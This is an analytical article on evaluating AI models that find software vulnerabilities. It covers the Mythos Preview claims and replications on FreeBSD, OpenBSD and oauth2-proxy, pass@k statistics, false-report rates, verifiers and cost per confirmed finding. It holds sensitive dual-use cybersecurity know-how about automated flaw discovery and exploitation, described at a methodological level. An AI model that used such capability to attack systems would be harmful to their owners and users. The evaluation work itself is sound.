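Semgrep's whole-file test only loosely resembles Anthropic's method, which Semgrep says it follows. The agents used by Carlini and colleagues also started from one file each, but could run the program, add debugging code and test their guesses, and Anthropic paid for a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. Semgrep's result is good evidence that a plain prompt works badly on these files, but weak evidence about what the same models would find in Anthropic's harness.

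Semgrep also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the kind of conventional software it recommends for picking out suspicious code before asking a model. Vidoc concludes that the hard parts are validation and prioritisation, which its product offers.

### Three thousand false reports

In Anthropic's harness, Mythos Preview also received hints about which files to examine, but the hints came from its own ranking and most were wrong. A team with enough money could skip the ranking and send an agent to every file. An agent would then almost certainly examine the right code, without anyone knowing beforehand where the flaw was. Fort uses this to argue that many adequate models looking everywhere can beat one brilliant model that has to choose where to look.

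The difficulty is that a model that looks everywhere can also raise false alarms everywhere. Take a program with 10,000 functions, one of which contains a flaw. Suppose the model always recognises the flaw but also reports a problem in 30% of the sound functions:

false reports = 9,999 × 0.30 ≈ 3,000

share of reports that are real = 1 / 3,001 ≈ 0.03%

At ten minutes per report, a reviewer would spend 500 hours to find one flaw. To keep false reports from outnumbering real ones, the model could wrongly flag only one in 10,000 functions that have no flaw.

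AISLE's models raised false alarms in 68% of their runs on the repaired FreeBSD function. Their rate on ordinary functions may be much lower, because repaired code still resembles flawed code. But even a 1% rate across about 10,000 functions would produce about 100 false reports for the single real one. A test that supplies only the vulnerable function can't reveal these false alarms, and a model that called every function vulnerable would get a perfect score on it.

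A good verifier can make broad scanning practical. If it rejected 99% of the false reports and kept 80% of the real ones, the reviewer in the example would face 30 false reports and have an 80% chance of seeing the flaw. For memory errors, running a test under AddressSanitizer can do better. Carlini and colleagues say this check is why they had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. Much of the credit for such a result belongs to the verifier, which a weaker model could also use if it could write a test that triggers the flaw.

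The evidence is less clear for other kinds of flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the public doesn't know how often Mythos Preview wrongly called code vulnerable. Anthropic's figures on how often reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings don't measure this.

### Scanning the FreeBSD kernel

AISLE responded to the criticism of its hints by building nano-analyzer, a small open-source program that scans whole codebases without running the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes its three stages. For each file, a cheap model first writes a short security briefing that covers where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

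The model writes a briefing for every file, flawed or not, to replace the context that AISLE's staff had written by hand. This removes the most obvious objection to the earlier test.

AISLE first tried nano-analyzer on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three of the six models had also taken part in the earlier retest with the isolated function, where they found the flaw in all nine runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired code in four of nine. With nano-analyzer, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and raised a false alarm in one of nine. The comparison is imperfect because the models now had to read the whole file, and AISLE counted a false alarm only if it concerned this flaw. Still, the results suggest that the filter removed most of the false alarms and some of the real findings.

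AISLE then used OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-nano to scan about 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the automatic review. AISLE's staff sorted them by the program's confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. The company spent less than $100 in total on model use for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD scans and all the related tests.

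When Fort wrote, outside confirmation was limited. Rick Macklem, who maintains FreeBSD's file-sharing code, had confirmed one bug and was preparing a fix. Fort lists a second bug in the same function as confirmed, but he credits Macklem with confirming only the first. AISLE had reported a roughly 26-year-old memory error in FreeBSD's networking code, along with a test that triggered it under AddressSanitizer. The FreeBSD security team was still investigating how serious the error was. The OpenBSD reports were also pending.

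The scan shows that a very cheap model can help find real bugs without being told which files contain them, but not how many it misses. If 350 suspected flaws survived and the ranking were no better than chance, a real one would have a 10% chance of being among the 35 that people reviewed. If the model also had a two-in-three chance of recognizing the flaw in the first place, as GPT-5.4-nano had on the known flaw, the overall chance of finding it would be about 7%. A good ranking could make this much higher, but Fort doesn't report where the confirmed bugs ranked. The coding assistants and people who checked the results also deserve part of the credit.

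Knowledge of the flaw could have influenced the scanner's design. FreeBSD's public change log dates the fix to 26 March 2026, before Anthropic's announcement and AISLE's experiments. The prompts concentrate on memory errors in C and C++, the flaw's class, and AISLE used the flaw to check that the scanner worked. The scanner's success on it is therefore weak evidence. The one bug a maintainer confirmed was in the same part of FreeBSD, although the scanner used the same prompts everywhere.

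The 26-year-old memory error is better evidence, because the designers couldn't have fitted the scanner to a bug they didn't know about. But nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and some of the others weren't found by any model. AISLE's commercial system evidently does things that this simple scanner can't.

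### A search by the author of the bug

Niels Provos, a security engineer, had an unusual advantage when he tried to repeat the OpenBSD finding because he had added the flawed code in 1998. He argues on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, that such discoveries depend on the harness as well as the model. The central agent in his own harness, IronCurtain, never reads the target's source code. It keeps a journal of the investigation and decides which specialised agent should work next.

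Provos pointed an early version of the workflow at the flawed code. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code but couldn't start an OpenBSD machine to test it. Provos then worked directly with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, steering it towards a fuzzer that found the exact trigger and later towards a test that crashed a real system. In terms of the three steps, Provos chose the code, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the flaw, and Provos and Opus 4.6 confirmed it together. The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the flaw when run in this harness, but not that the harness would have picked out the flawed code from the rest of OpenBSD.

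Provos used what went wrong to improve IronCurtain's prompts and journal, so the known bug shaped the design. His later searches are better evidence because he chose each project but does not report giving any hint about where its flaws were. With Opus 4.6, the harness found an unreported vulnerability in a widely used media framework, though the final test needed some human guidance. With the open-weight model GLM 5.1, it found an 18-year-old flaw in another library and wrote a test that triggered it under a memory-error detector. Altogether, Provos reports vulnerabilities and significant bugs in four projects.

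Provos had withheld the projects' names while their maintainers prepared fixes, so readers had to rely on his tests. He also didn't compare his harness with a plain coding agent, which might have found the same flaws. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't operate the workflow at all, and Provos accepts that a harness needs a model with some minimum capability. His results with GLM 5.1 suggest that this minimum is well below the level of Mythos Preview for at least some flaws.

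### The same system with and without a hint

The experiments so far changed the hint, the harness and often the model together. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test that changed only the hint. The harness, also called Ulysses, tries to turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit for a web application. The researchers hide a secret in the running application, such as a random string in a protected file, and a separate program checks whether the agent has obtained it, so the agent can't declare its own success.

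The benchmark contains 25 applications with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Ulysses had the source code every time, and Oke and colleagues varied what else it knew:

| Information given to Ulysses | Applications exploited, of 25 |
|---|---|
| No hint | 4 |
| Findings from Semgrep's conventional scanner | 3 |
| Facts from the public advisory | 10 |

The advisory facts name the kind of weakness, the affected component and what an attacker could achieve, so they reveal more than a location. The scanner's findings sometimes include the right location, but among many wrong ones. Ulysses did no better with these findings than with no hints, although a difference of one application could easily be chance.

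Oke and colleagues conclude that finding the location is the main bottleneck and that Ulysses "reliably" builds an exploit once it has one. Their numbers don't support this very well, since it failed on 15 of the 25 applications even with the advisory. If the advisory makes the search certain to succeed and changes nothing else, then recognition and confirmation together succeed 10 times in 25, or 40% of the time. The unaided search must then also succeed 40% of the time:

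0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 = 4 of 25

On this reading, search is as large an obstacle as recognition and exploitation together. Perfect recognition and exploitation without better search would also raise the total from 4 to 10. Search may be the smaller obstacle, because the advisory probably helps with recognition too.

In one of the paper's examples, Ulysses had no hint but eventually identified the vulnerable code in rConfig, a tool for managing network equipment. It then failed because it misjudged whether an attacker could reach the flaw, because of a protective component used elsewhere in the program. It succeeded when it was given the scanner's findings.

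Each result also comes from a single run per application. If the advisory turned six failures into successes and caused no new failures, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in 32. The evidence would be weaker if Ulysses also failed with the advisory on some applications it had exploited without it. The advisory plausibly helps, but the size of the effect could be quite different in another set of runs.

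### The claims about Mythos Preview

These experiments substantially weaken the idea that only a restricted model could recognise the flaws Anthropic showcased. Small open models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when given the relevant function, and Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws when given the relevant file and a suitable harness. The evidence is weaker for FFmpeg and wolfSSL, where public models fell short even with the right file. All of these tests used the few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which may not resemble the thousands that Anthropic was still keeping secret.

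There is also some reason to doubt that Mythos is the best tool for finding every kind of flaw. Fort later said that AISLE, his own company, had found six new CVEs in curl after Mythos had examined it. In August 2026, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found. The test covered one type of web flaw, in which a user can reach another person's data by changing an identifier. Mythos ran in an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw, and Semgrep scored it with a different method from the other models, so the harness and the scoring may explain part of its low rank.

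Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview went from a general request to a confirmed flaw without human help is still largely untested. AISLE's first test, Semgrep and Vidoc all started from the right function or file. Nano-analyzer and IronCurtain searched more widely, but they found different bugs, and people helped check some of them. A direct test would be to run Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's simple harness on the unpatched version of FreeBSD, with as many runs as Mythos Preview had, and count both false reports and real findings.

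Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier models in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer of those false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. In curl, one of the five flaws it reported was real, a far better rate than one in 3,000. Tests that supply only the vulnerable function can't detect such an advantage.

They also provide little evidence about exploits. AISLE asked its models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's defences were missing, but nobody built or ran what they proposed. The exploit was too long for the space available, and none of the models proposed Mythos Preview's solution of delivering it in several parts. Several suggested other workarounds that might or might not have worked. Vidoc didn't attempt an exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, another company had already used Opus 4.6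 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

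## Counting repeated attempts

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence of how often a configuration finds a flaw. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three repetitions of the same test, although Gemini came close.

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. If a tester runs a configuration n times on one bug and c of the runs succeed, the estimate is

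pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 runs and 3 successes, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 21 of them miss all three successes. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. For a set of bugs, the tester makes this calculation for each bug and averages the results.

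Chen and colleagues warn that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 83% for a rate of 30% and k = 5, produces a biased estimate. For a single bug, the estimate is too low on average. Their own estimator needs n to be well above k, because when k equals n it gives 100% after any success and 0% after none. They used 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100.

### Bugs that differ in difficulty

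The shortcut instead overestimates pass@k when p is an average over many bugs. Suppose one configuration finds each of ten bugs half the time, while another always finds five of them and never finds the other five. Pass@1 is 50% for both. If the attempts are independent, the first configuration misses a given bug ten times in a row with probability (1/2)^10, so its pass@10 is about 99.9%. The second configuration's pass@10 is still 50%, but the shortcut gives 99.9% for both.

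The correct formula averages the chance of failure over the bugs, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026):

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the success rate on bug i. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the shortcut with an averaged p is an upper bound, which pass@k reaches only if every bug is equally difficult. In a less extreme case, where success rates range evenly from 0 to 1, pass@10 is about 91%.

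For large k, pass@k depends mostly on the hardest bugs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the shape of the pass@k curve follows from how many problems have success rates close to zero. It is hard to distinguish a bug that a system finds 1% of the time from one it never finds with only five runs, so pass@5 is a poor guide to pass@500.

Results on real flaws can resemble those of the second configuration more than the first. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), one agent configuration tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second. If all the flaws had been equally difficult, it would have reproduced about 79 in at least one of the two runs, but it reproduced 63. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none.

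Such results also limit what repetition can reveal about a configuration's average performance. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent attempts that n correlated ones are worth:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem. In *Patch-to-PoC* it is about 0.64, estimated from the two full runs. Ten runs on each of the 100 flaws would then measure the average success rate about as precisely as one run on each of 150 different flaws. More runs can still raise pass@k, which the formula does not cover. But a tester who wants to know how a system performs on kernel flaws in general should usually add flaws before adding runs.

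Failures can also recur because the harness omits the same things every time. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. Their harness lists suspicious places in the code using rules drawn from past fixes, and the model then judges each one. The old version contained 21 flaws that the maintainers later disclosed and fixed, but the harness passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four.

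Over all 21 flaws, pass@1 was thus about 5% and pass@10 was 19%. The shortcut would have predicted 39% for ten runs. Even unlimited runs could not raise the rate above 24%, because 16 of the flaws never reached the model.

### Two hundred runs on the Linux kernel

In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan repeatedly tested OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). He had already found a use-after-free by hand in ksmbd's code for handling Kerberos logins. A use-after-free is a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

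Heelan called o3 directly, without tools or an agent loop, but he gave it specific instructions and chose the code it would read. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, described the design of ksmbd and the threats it faces, and asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false report. The small context held the handler for session-setup requests and the functions it calls, to a depth of three calls, which was needed to include everything relevant to the flaw. The large context held the handlers for all SMB commands. Both included the code that receives requests and closes connections.

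| | Small context | Large context |
|---|---|---|
| Code supplied | About 3,300 lines | About 12,000 lines |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that found the known flaw | 8 | 1 |
| Runs that reported no bug | 66 | Not stated |
| False reports | 28 | Not stated |

The small-context figures add up to 102, which Heelan doesn't explain. Some runs may have contained more than one report. For the large context, he gives only the ratio of real to false reports, about 1 to 50.

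The standard estimator gives a pass@10 for the known flaw of 58% with the small context and 10% with the large one. If the two contexts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the extra code probably made the flaw harder to find.

While reading the large-context output, Heelan noticed a report of a second use-after-free, in the code that logs users off. He hadn't known about this flaw, which became CVE-2025-37899. He doesn't say how many runs reported it. If it was one in 100, the pass@100 estimate is 100%, but a system with a true success rate of 1% would find the flaw in only 63% of batches of 100 runs. Heelan also picked out this flaw after seeing the results. In the same 100 runs, o3 may have missed other flaws that it finds 1% of the time.

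### Choosing the right attempt

Pass@k counts a bug as found if any of the k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that picks the best attempt. In their study, the model Codex-S wrote a correct function for 37.7% of programming problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts and the benchmark's tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the attempt the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from repetition therefore depended on having the tests.

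Without a verifier, more runs produce more false reports as well as more correct ones. Heelan's hundred small-context runs produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, so ten runs would produce 0.8 and 2.8 on average. About 22% of the reports are correct however many runs there are. Taking a vote would be worse, because two-thirds of the runs concluded that there was no bug. Bay and Yearick point out that more samples make a vote more likely to pick the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

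Heelan verified the new flaw himself, recognising a real bug among dozens of bad reports. A reader commented that Heelan had "technically" made the discovery. Heelan replied that false reports don't matter if some mechanism can filter them out, and compared using a model to fuzzing. This is reasonable for a pipeline that has such a mechanism, but the only filter in his experiment was his own expertise.

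A correct answer can easily go unnoticed. Some of o3's reports explained why Heelan's proposed fix for the Kerberos flaw was inadequate, but he realised that it was inadequate only after reading about the second flaw. He doubts that he would have studied every report closely enough to see the problem.

Agreement between runs is a simple substitute for a verifier. In the repeated scans by Tal and colleagues, most findings that matched Snyk's scanner recurred in all five runs, but only 14% of the unmatched ones did. Keeping only recurring findings would shorten the list considerably but favour bugs that are easy to find. A rule requiring a finding to appear in half the runs would have discarded the Kerberos flaw.

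Models can also check their own findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a later review of 1,232 reports that the models had rejected after a second look judged 680 to be real. Many of the 680 repeated a flaw that the model had kept elsewhere in the same run. When each flaw is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, about one in ten of the total.

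If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, repeated attempts can improve results only up to a limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write code repeatedly until it passed a small set of tests, then checked it with a larger set. Some of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger one even with unlimited retries, because too much of their passing code was wrong. When a wrong answer carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The limit matters little when AddressSanitizer checks for memory errors, but much more when the verifier is another model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding model judges can increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots.

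The same paper recommends remeasuring the verifier's error rate whenever the model that produces the answers changes, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Changing the model may therefore affect how well the verifier works, even if the verifier's code stays the same.

### Retries and credit

Retries are part of the harness, so a system that makes many attempts can beat a single call to a better model. Heelan also ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the small context, and it found the Kerberos flaw in 3 of 100 runs. With a perfect verifier, his counts imply the following:

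| Attempts | o3 finds the flaw | Sonnet 3.7 finds the flaw | Gap, in points | Expected false reports from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 58% | 27% | 31 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 88% | 12 | 14 |

Sonnet 3.7 with ten attempts would find the flaw more than three times as often as o3 with one. This comparison mainly measures the number of attempts, but somebody who published only those two figures might conclude that a clever harness had made up for a weaker model. Even with equal attempts, o3's advantage is 5, 31 or 12 points depending on k, so a model's contribution is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

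The Pillow experiment can be misread in a similar way. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini together reported 97–99% of what GPT-5.5 and two other newer models each reported in one run. But a single run of GPT-5 mini covered 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, which is about how much two runs of GPT-5 mini overlap. The rise from 78% came from extra attempts. The ten runs also flagged 243 places in the code, compared with 127 for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues didn't confirm these findings by running the code, so some of the additional ones are probably mistakes.

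Comparisons across experiments are even harder. *slice*, noperator's follow-up to Heelan's post, describes a harness that found the Kerberos flaw in all ten runs. A deliberately broad search with CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, produced 1,722 possible use-after-free flaws, and a limit on call depth reduced them to 217. GPT-5 mini then cut the list to about nine, which GPT-5 examined in detail.

Ten out of ten is clearly better than 8 out of 100, but both the model and the harness had changed, and noperator wrote the search to target this flaw. A "run" also means something different in each experiment. Each of Heelan's runs was a single call to o3, whereas a run of Slice makes about 226 model calls, nearly all on different candidates. Testing GPT-5 with Heelan's prompt, and o3 inside Slice, would help separate the effects of the two changes.

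### Small samples

Ten runs leave a wide range of possible success rates. Suppose one configuration finds a bug in 3 of 10 runs and another finds it in 6 of 10. The exact 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count, is about 7% to 65% for the first and 26% to 88% for the second. If the two were equally good, tests with nine total successes would still show a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. With 30 and 60 successes in 100 runs each, the intervals shrink to about 21–40% and 50–70%, and the difference is clear.

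Perfect and zero scores are uncertain too. The interval for Slice's ten out of ten runs from 69% to 100%. A model that failed all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 37%.

Even a hundred runs may be too few to tell two models apart when successes are rare. The intervals for o3's and Sonnet 3.7's success rates on the Kerberos flaw are about 4–15% and 1–9%. Heelan describes the difference as a two- to threefold improvement on this benchmark, but two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five.

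The problem also affects harness comparisons. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. Over two runs each, the detailed prompt raised the number of confirmed flaws by an average of 20% for the model Composer-2.5 and made no difference for GPT-5.5. But according to the study, a model's results with the minimal prompt can shift by a third from one run to the next, so neither result is precise enough to show how much the richer harness contributed.

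### What to report

For each bug, a report should give the number of runs (n), the number that succeeded (c), and the number of attempts the score allows (k). It should also name the verifier that decided which runs succeeded and state whether the runs shared any information. The standard estimator assumes that any k of the n runs are an equally fair sample. That assumption fails if later runs can read notes left by earlier ones. In that case, the tester should treat the whole chain of runs as one attempt and repeat it from the beginning.

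Runs can share information in less obvious ways than through a file of notes. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in AI agents, and reports seven or eight validated flaws in each of five runs on the coding agent Aider. All five runs used the same audit graph, a map of the agent's code with suspected weaknesses already marked. The steady count therefore shows how much the later stages vary when the map stays fixed. If the map had missed a flaw, all five runs would probably have missed it too.

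## Comparing systems at equal cost

Two systems can cost very different amounts for the same number of attempts, because an attempt can be a single model call, as in Heelan's experiment, or hundreds, as in Slice. Comparing systems at equal cost avoids this problem, provided that the cost includes every expense of getting the result.

Cost per confirmed finding is the whole cost of a search divided by the number of flaws it confirmed:

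cost per confirmed finding = (tokens + computing + verification + human review + share of the cost of building the harness) / confirmed findings

The token and computing costs include the runs that found nothing. An invented search might look like this:

| Invented data: one search | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tokens for 20 runs, 16 of which found nothing | $200 |
| Sandboxes and test machines | $40 |
| Automatic verification | $60 |
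| Human review of 30 candidates, 15 minutes each at $80 an hour | $600 |
| One two-hundredth of a harness that cost $20,000 to build | $100 |
| Total | $1,000 |

If the search confirmed four flaws, each cost $250, although the tokens for each successful run cost $10. The $250 includes a share of the harness's cost, based on a guess that the team will use the harness for 200 searches. If the team used it only for this search, each flaw would have cost $5,225.

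Published figures usually cover less. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, proposes "expected cost per success", the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends this measure for attackers who can try many targets, retry without consequence and need only occasional success. A defender who wants to find every serious flaw in one program also needs to know how many the search missed.

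A low cost per success can mean that a model did very little. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string, and counted only the cost of model tokens. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the puzzles at a reported $1.16 each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle, at $0.42, but it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and those refusals added almost nothing to its total cost.

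All of these costs seem to be three times too high by Irregular's definition. Each model attempted every puzzle three times, and Kassianik and colleagues apparently divide the cost of all three passes by the average number of puzzles solved in one pass. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 must cover more than one pass, because 39 attempts capped at $2.10 each could cost at most $81.90. Dividing by all successful attempts instead lowers GPT-5.5's figure from $1.16 to about $0.39. The ranking stays the same, but comparing the $1.16 with a figure from another study would be misleading.

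### Equal tokens, dollars, time or attempts

Testers can hold four different things equal, and each answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often does one try succeed? | One try may be much longer than another |
| Tokens | Which model makes better use of the same amount of text? | Tokens have very different prices |
| Dollars | What should a buyer with a fixed budget run? | Prices change |
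| Time | Which system finds the flaw first? | Speed depends on how many agents run at once |

Models given the same number of tokens can differ widely in cost. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model up to 100 million tokens per run to attack a simulated company network. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far than Opus 4.5 on the same number of tokens, but the price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs. AISI averaged ten runs per model and didn't test whether the best of 71 DeepSeek runs would get further.

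Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same task. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. For equal numbers of tokens, Opus costs 71 times as much. The gap was smaller on these tasks perhaps because DeepSeek used more tokens.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave several models the same agent and the same budget of one million weighted tokens, which count some kinds of token more heavily than others. On 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Opus 4.6 scored 46%, and GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 32%, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles. CAISI then compared the costs of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks from several fields, using only the tasks that both models solved. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek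 cost from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

Comparing costs only on tasks that every model solved prevents a model from looking cheap because it solved only the easy ones. But it leaves out the money spent on failures, which is most of the cost in a search for rare flaws. Two models could cost the same on the tasks they both solved even if one failed ten times as often on the rest.

Comparing systems over equal time can reflect a tester's access to the model more than the model's ability. AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel covered about 35,000 files in ten hours. Fort estimates that each file took about a minute, so the scanner must have handled nearly 60 files at once on average. Fort kept it to that pace to stay within modest usage limits on the model, and expects the same scan could run much faster.

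### Many cheap runs or one expensive run

In an April 2026 post, Hacktron argues that a small model with a 50% chance of finding a zero-day is a better choice than a large one with a 90% chance if the small one costs a tenth as much. If the runs are independent, four runs of the small model find the flaw with probability

1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%

at 40% of the large model's price. A team that could recognise the flaw and stop as soon as it appeared would need two runs on average, or 20% of the price.

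As with pass@k, the result depends on whether the 50% applies to every bug or is an average over easier and harder ones.

| Small model's chance per run | Found after 4 runs, at 40% of the large model's price | Found after 10 runs, at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every bug | 93.75% | 99.9% |
| 80% on half the bugs, 20% on the rest | 79% | 95% |
| 100% on half the bugs, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% |

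In the middle case, the small model needs eight runs to overtake the large one, so using it saves only a fifth of the price. In the last case, a team could spend any amount and still miss half the bugs.

Hacktron limits its claim to ordinary applications and accepts that browsers and kernels may need the largest models. It says ordinary applications make up 99% of the total, but gives no measurement to support this. In the company's later test on Fider, Pedhapati and colleagues concede that a given model cannot find some bugs, whatever harness it uses.

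Larger budgets did little for business-logic flaws, where a program breaks its own rules, such as by letting a user approve something only a manager should. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes an experiment that raised the original limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt on ten such tasks. Of 160 attempts, eight succeeded, 131 failed and safeguards blocked 21. Five of the successes finished within the original limits, so the larger budget can explain at most three. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. The agents searched for longer without working out which user, object and program state would expose the flaw.

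### Two flaws in oauth2-proxy

Hacktron tested its argument on oauth2-proxy, a program that makes users log in before they can reach a website. A Hacktron researcher had already used Claude Code to find two zero-days in it that let an outsider bypass the login. The company then ran eight models in its own harness and counted how often each found the two flaws. The last two columns below, calculated from Hacktron's figures, divide the cost of a run by the average number of known flaws found per run. The first of these columns leaves out the cost of checking candidates, and the second adds an assumed $1 for each candidate.

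| Model | Flaw A | Flaw B | Candidates per run | Cost per run | Cost per known flaw found | With $1 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9/10 | 10/10 | 264 | $3.70 | $2 | $141 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1/10 | 3/10 | 78 | $2.80 | $7 | $202 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7/10 | 6/10 | 490 | $10 | $8 | $385 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 30 | $12 | $11 | $38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 180 | $7.30 | $24 | $624 |
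| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6/8 | 6/8 | 390 | $55 | $37 | $297 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7/7 | 5/7 | 260 | $79 | $46 | $198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5/6 | 2/6 | 1,120 | $122 | $105 | $1,065 |

Before findings are checked, the results favour small models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found the two flaws at least as reliably as Opus 4.6 overall, for about a twentieth of the price. Hacktron treats Flash Lite as an outlier and suspects that Hacktron's own prompts suit it, because the company's engineers often use small models such as Flash during development. Without Flash Lite, the case for small models depends on running them more than once. Two runs of GPT-5.4-mini would cost $20 in total and have a 91% chance of finding flaw A, while Opus found it in all seven of its runs, at $79 each.

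Hacktron makes the same calculation for GPT-5.4-nano, which has "only a 10% chance" of finding flaw A in one run but would have close to a 90% chance with 20 runs. The 10% estimate comes from a single success in ten runs. If the true rate were 2%, 20 runs would find the flaw only a third of the time.

The larger problem is that Hacktron measured these results before its validation stage, which leaves out a cost large enough to change which model is cheapest. At $1 per check, GPT-5.4 becomes by far the cheapest because it produces so few candidates, and GPT-5.4-nano loses its advantage over Opus. Automatic checks may cost less than $1, but GPT-5.4 becomes cheaper than Flash Lite once a check costs more than about eight cents. Some of the other candidates may also be real, which would lower the cost per finding.

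Token prices predicted the cost of a scan poorly. Sonnet 4.6 scans cost more than Opus 4.6 scans because Sonnet produced many candidates, which led the harness to make more calls. GPT-5.4 cost only slightly more per run than GPT-5.4-mini, although its tokens cost over three times as much on Fort's price list.

Some of the failures also came from the harness. Flaw A is dangerous only when oauth2-proxy works alongside another server. Hacktron compared a prompt that led to the flaw with one that didn't, and only the first mentioned this setup. More runs won't help if the harness leaves the setup out of every prompt.

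Hacktron says its harness could find both flaws for about $12, compared with about $200 in tokens and one or two days of a professional's work in the original search. The $12 doesn't include building the harness or checking the candidates. Hacktron also knew which two candidates to look for, unlike the researcher who first found the flaws.

### Findings plotted against spending

A budget curve shows how many flaws a configuration finds, or tasks it solves, as its budget grows. Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of runs by setting a high cap, recording how much each run had spent when it succeeded, and counting the successes that would have fit under each lower cap. Kassianik and colleagues drew their curves this way. The agents had no information about their budgets, so agents told that they had a small budget might produce a different curve.

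AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. A run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the total cost depended mainly on the number of tasks and repeats.

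The pattern can be written as

success rate = a + b × log₂(budget)

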